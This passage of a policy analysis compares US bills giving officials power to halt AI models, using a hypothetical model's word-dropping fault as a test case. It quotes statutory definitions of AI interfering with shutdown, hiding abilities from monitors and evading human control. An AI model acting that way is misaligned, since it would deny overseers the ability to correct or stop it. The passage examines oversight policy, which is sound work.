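Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, after notice and a chance for a hearing. A minor violation would not count if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it.

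### Would the missing "not" trigger the bill?

A covered incident is one in which an AI, outside structured testing, does any of the following: interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down; hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; does something that neither its developer nor its operator intended and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage; or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend (a "loss-of-control scenario").

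Nobody intended Alder to drop the word "not", so the fault could qualify once it had done enough damage, but that might take a long time. If the fault killed three patients and one driver a year in the United States, it would take two and a half years to reach ten deaths. If each wrongly refused loan cost an applicant $500, losses would reach $100 million after 200,000 refusals.

The bill also leaves unclear whether the department could add these harms together, because it refers to an "occurrence" of unintended conduct. Officials could treat the fault as one course of conduct in many products, while the developer could argue that each misread document was a separate occurrence. Congress could settle this by specifying that harms with a common cause count together.

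The loss-of-control clause might provide a quicker route. Its examples include an AI that behaves contrary to its operator's instructions in a "high-stakes context", with no minimum number of deaths. If the triage company had told Alder not to move a patient down the queue, and Alder missed the "not", this example could fit on a literal reading. The developer would reply that Alder had misread an instruction and was not pursuing a goal. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes the clause as covering risky actions that the developer did not intend, which would include many ordinary errors.

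The bill was a response to the Hugging Face incident but might not have covered it either. Broadband Breakfast notes that the break-in began during a structured test of an unreleased OpenAI model, and the bill excludes testing and applies only to systems offered to others.

The bill gives sector regulators no role. The medical regulator could not demand an order, and the department would not have to consult it or send it the company's incident reports. The cybersecurity agency already works with the departments responsible for critical industries, including the Treasury for finance and the Department of Health and Human Services for health care, so officials might well ask those departments for help. They would need that help with a slow fault, because the evidence would be in complaints about triage tools, loans and cars. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident they knew about,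 but the developer might know less than the regulators.

### Fear of the switch itself

Under the bill, the Secretary would need a finding and would have to consult two other officials before shutting down AI, and the decision could end up in court. The headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) is therefore too strong when it warns that the government could do this "on a whim". But the worry behind it is reasonable, because the Secretary would also decide the company's request for reconsideration, and the company could be offline for weeks before judges ruled.

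The broad definition of an incident makes this worse. The title of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) refers to systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but three of the four kinds of covered incident require no harm. An official who wanted to punish a company could probably find a time when its model ignored an instruction.

The June order that took two Anthropic models offline makes such abuse easier to imagine, because it came while the government was in a separate dispute with the company.

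Supporters of a central power can also cite the same episode, since the government halted those models without a kill switch law, by stretching export controls. A statute could at least require written reasons and a report to Congress. Without one, officials can still improvise, though a company may find an improvised order easier to defeat in court than one that Congress has clearly authorised.

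A criminal or foreign state could also attack the switch. If one command stopped Alder everywhere, anyone who stole the right passwords, forged an order or bribed an employee could disable tools in hospitals and banks at the same time. The graduated controls would create more targets, because an attacker might prefer to slow a model down or cut off one group of customers, which people would take longer to notice.

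Under the bill, the department would order a shutdown and the company's staff would carry it out, so the government could not switch a model off directly. Developers of hosted models can already switch them off, so some risk of an unauthorised shutdown exists today. The bill could increase that risk by encouraging companies to make shutdown faster and more centralised, and it does not expressly require them to protect the mechanism from intruders. The department could add protections in its rules, for instance by requiring companies to have two employees approve each shutdown and to have a way of confirming that an order is genuine.

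Whether the switch is worth having depends on how often it would prevent a disaster and how often someone would misuse it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it had a 1% chance each year of preventing $1 billion in harm, and that a wrongful shutdown would cost $200 million. The switch would be worth having only if the chance of a wrongful shutdown were below 5% a year. Nobody has good estimates of the real numbers. Limiting how long an order can last and giving hospitals a reliable backup would reduce the harm from a wrongful shutdown, making the switch easier to justify.

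### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model and would create an Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In an announcement reproduced in Capitol Releases' *What They're Saying*, Trahan says a broad coalition supports the bill, though sponsors naturally list supporters in such announcements.

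The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike under the Kill Switch bill, the Secretary could act before any incident. An order could cover the whole model or only particular users and purposes, so the Secretary could in principle stop hospitals from using Alder without affecting its other uses.

The bill sets out a timetable for each order:

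| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Provisional order | Takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer first gets a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent |
| Hearing | The developer has 10 days to ask for one, and the Secretary must then decide within 30 days |
| Final order | Lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding |
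| Court review | A federal district court can review the final order |

The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with some redactions, and say what the developer must do to get them lifted. A developer would know much more about how to end the suspension than Anthropic did in June. But except on constitutional grounds, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, so a company could have its model suspended for up to 45 days without an ordinary court hearing. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

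Alder's fault would almost certainly not qualify as a catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a "single incident". The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction or cyberweapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control. A fault that killed one patient in each of 60 hospitals would meet neither requirement.

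The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might prevent a repeat of the June order, although officials could try to justify a similar order on different grounds, such as foreign espionage. The Food and Drug Administration could still recall the triage tool, because an ordinary danger to patients is not a catastrophic risk under the bill. But if Congress passed both this bill and the AI Kill Switch Act as written, a developer could argue that the Homeland Security order was invalid because the Kill Switch bill never mentions the FRONTIER Act's emergency section.

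On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, partly because the organisations evaluating models would not need a licence. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision was not precise enough and would be rewritten.

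Going to a judge first is the best protection against political abuse, and Anthropic has good reason to want it. It could delay action in an emergency, although American courts can issue temporary orders within hours when the evidence is ready. For a slow fault, the legal threshold matters more than the delay, because a judge asked to stop Alder over some wrongly ranked patients and refused loans would probably find no imminent catastrophe.

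| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a halt | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | A court, at the government's request |
| Trigger | An incident that has happened | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Stated role for sector regulators | None | None in emergency orders | None reported |
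| Would a slow shared fault qualify? | Possibly, after enough harm | Almost certainly not | Probably not |
| Latest known status | In a House committee | Introduced; sponsor has outlined changes | Draft under revision |

The November midterm elections changed the prospects for all three. Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. On 18 November, House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the House. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu wants the AI Kill Switch Act passed before the current Congress ends, but in late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. If Congress does not pass it by early January, it will expire and a member will have to reintroduce it.

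The FRONTIER Act faces the same deadline and may come back in a different form. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in areas such as incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead keep state laws that offer more protection, but no revised bill text had followed by late November. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

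### Supervising the developer as a company

A halt deals with a model after something has gone wrong, whereas bank supervisors examine how a bank is run and can make it correct weaknesses before it fails. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour similar supervision of the largest AI developers. They argue that many risks come from how a company works, including how it uses its models internally, and that a rule tied to one model's size soon goes out of date.

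The FRONTIER Act would apply its strictest rules to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an independent organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess how well the developer controls catastrophic risks. The assessor would report at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it was correcting, and the assessor would have seven more days to judge whether that was enough. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

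A larger group of developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would have to publish safety plans and pay for yearly audits. They would also have to file a yearly disclosure statement with the department. The statement would identify the company's owners and a contact for officials, but it would not be a licence that officials could revoke if they disliked a model.

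All these duties concern catastrophic risk, so an assessor might never look for missing words in loan summaries. To address shared faults, a legislature would have to add other duties. It could require Alder's developer to keep a list of customers in regulated industries, warn all of them within a day of confirming a serious fault, and keep the previous version ready for those that need it. None of this would require a government order to halt the model, and the warning alone would solve much of the problem of four regulators separately investigating the same fault.

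The main weakness of basing supervision on company size is that size is a poor guide to whether a company's models are safe. A well-run developer can still release a model that drops the word "not" from its output, and a small developer can build a dangerous model by adapting another company's open-weight model. Heavy supervision may also protect large developers from competitors that cannot afford it. Another concern is that the FRONTIER Act would protect its assessors from most lawsuits if they missed a catastrophic risk.

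A developer's size is a better guide to the risk of shared faults than to other dangers, since a fault spreads across industries only if many organisations use the model. But revenue is an imperfect measure of use, because a developer that gives its model away, as DeepSeek does, may have thousands of regulated users and very little revenue. To judge the risk of shared faults, a legislature would do better to count the hospitals, banks and other regulated firms that depend on a company's models, if it could get reliable figures.

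### The case for regulating uses alone

One proposal is for each regulator to make deployers prove that their products are safe, whichever model they use. On this view, no one needs a power over the model itself, because a fault like Alder's does no harm until somebody relies on a particular answer. A missing "not" can kill a patient if it occurs in a triage note, though it would be harmless in a children's story. The triage company chose that use, wrote the instructions and could have made a nurse check every ranking.

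This approach has several advantages. It puts the duty on the organisation that knows the patients or borrowers, and it does not affect students or shopkeepers. It works even for open-weight models, which cannot be withdrawn with a kill switch. It also gives officials no way to silence a company the government dislikes, and it creates no single mechanism that an attacker could use to disable every industry at once.

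A central power might make deployers more careless. A bank that expects the federal government to catch dangerous models may spend less on its own tests. If regulators instead required every hospital and bank to be able to run important services for a few weeks without its usual model, regulators could suspend a model without much fear of disrupting those services. The same preparations would help if the developer had an outage or went out of business.

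The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let states keep regulating how deployers and users employ AI, even where it stopped them from regulating developers.

The argument is strongest when a regulator has authority over the use. It is weaker when someone asks a general chatbot about chest pain or debt, because that use often falls outside every regulator's remit. Legislators could extend a regulator's remit to such uses, as ministers in Britain can now do for chatbots that produce illegal content, without giving anyone power over the underlying model. They would have to define the uses carefully, or a financial advice regulator could end up policing ordinary conversation.

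Deployers also cannot repair a model they do not control. The triage company and the bank can each add a filter, but each must first discover the fault. If a hundred companies have to find it separately, many will find it late and some never will. Supporters of regulating uses can reply that deployers will demand repairs through their contracts and leave developers that refuse. A large bank may have enough influence over Alder's developer to get repairs this way, but a small company that makes a triage tool probably does not.
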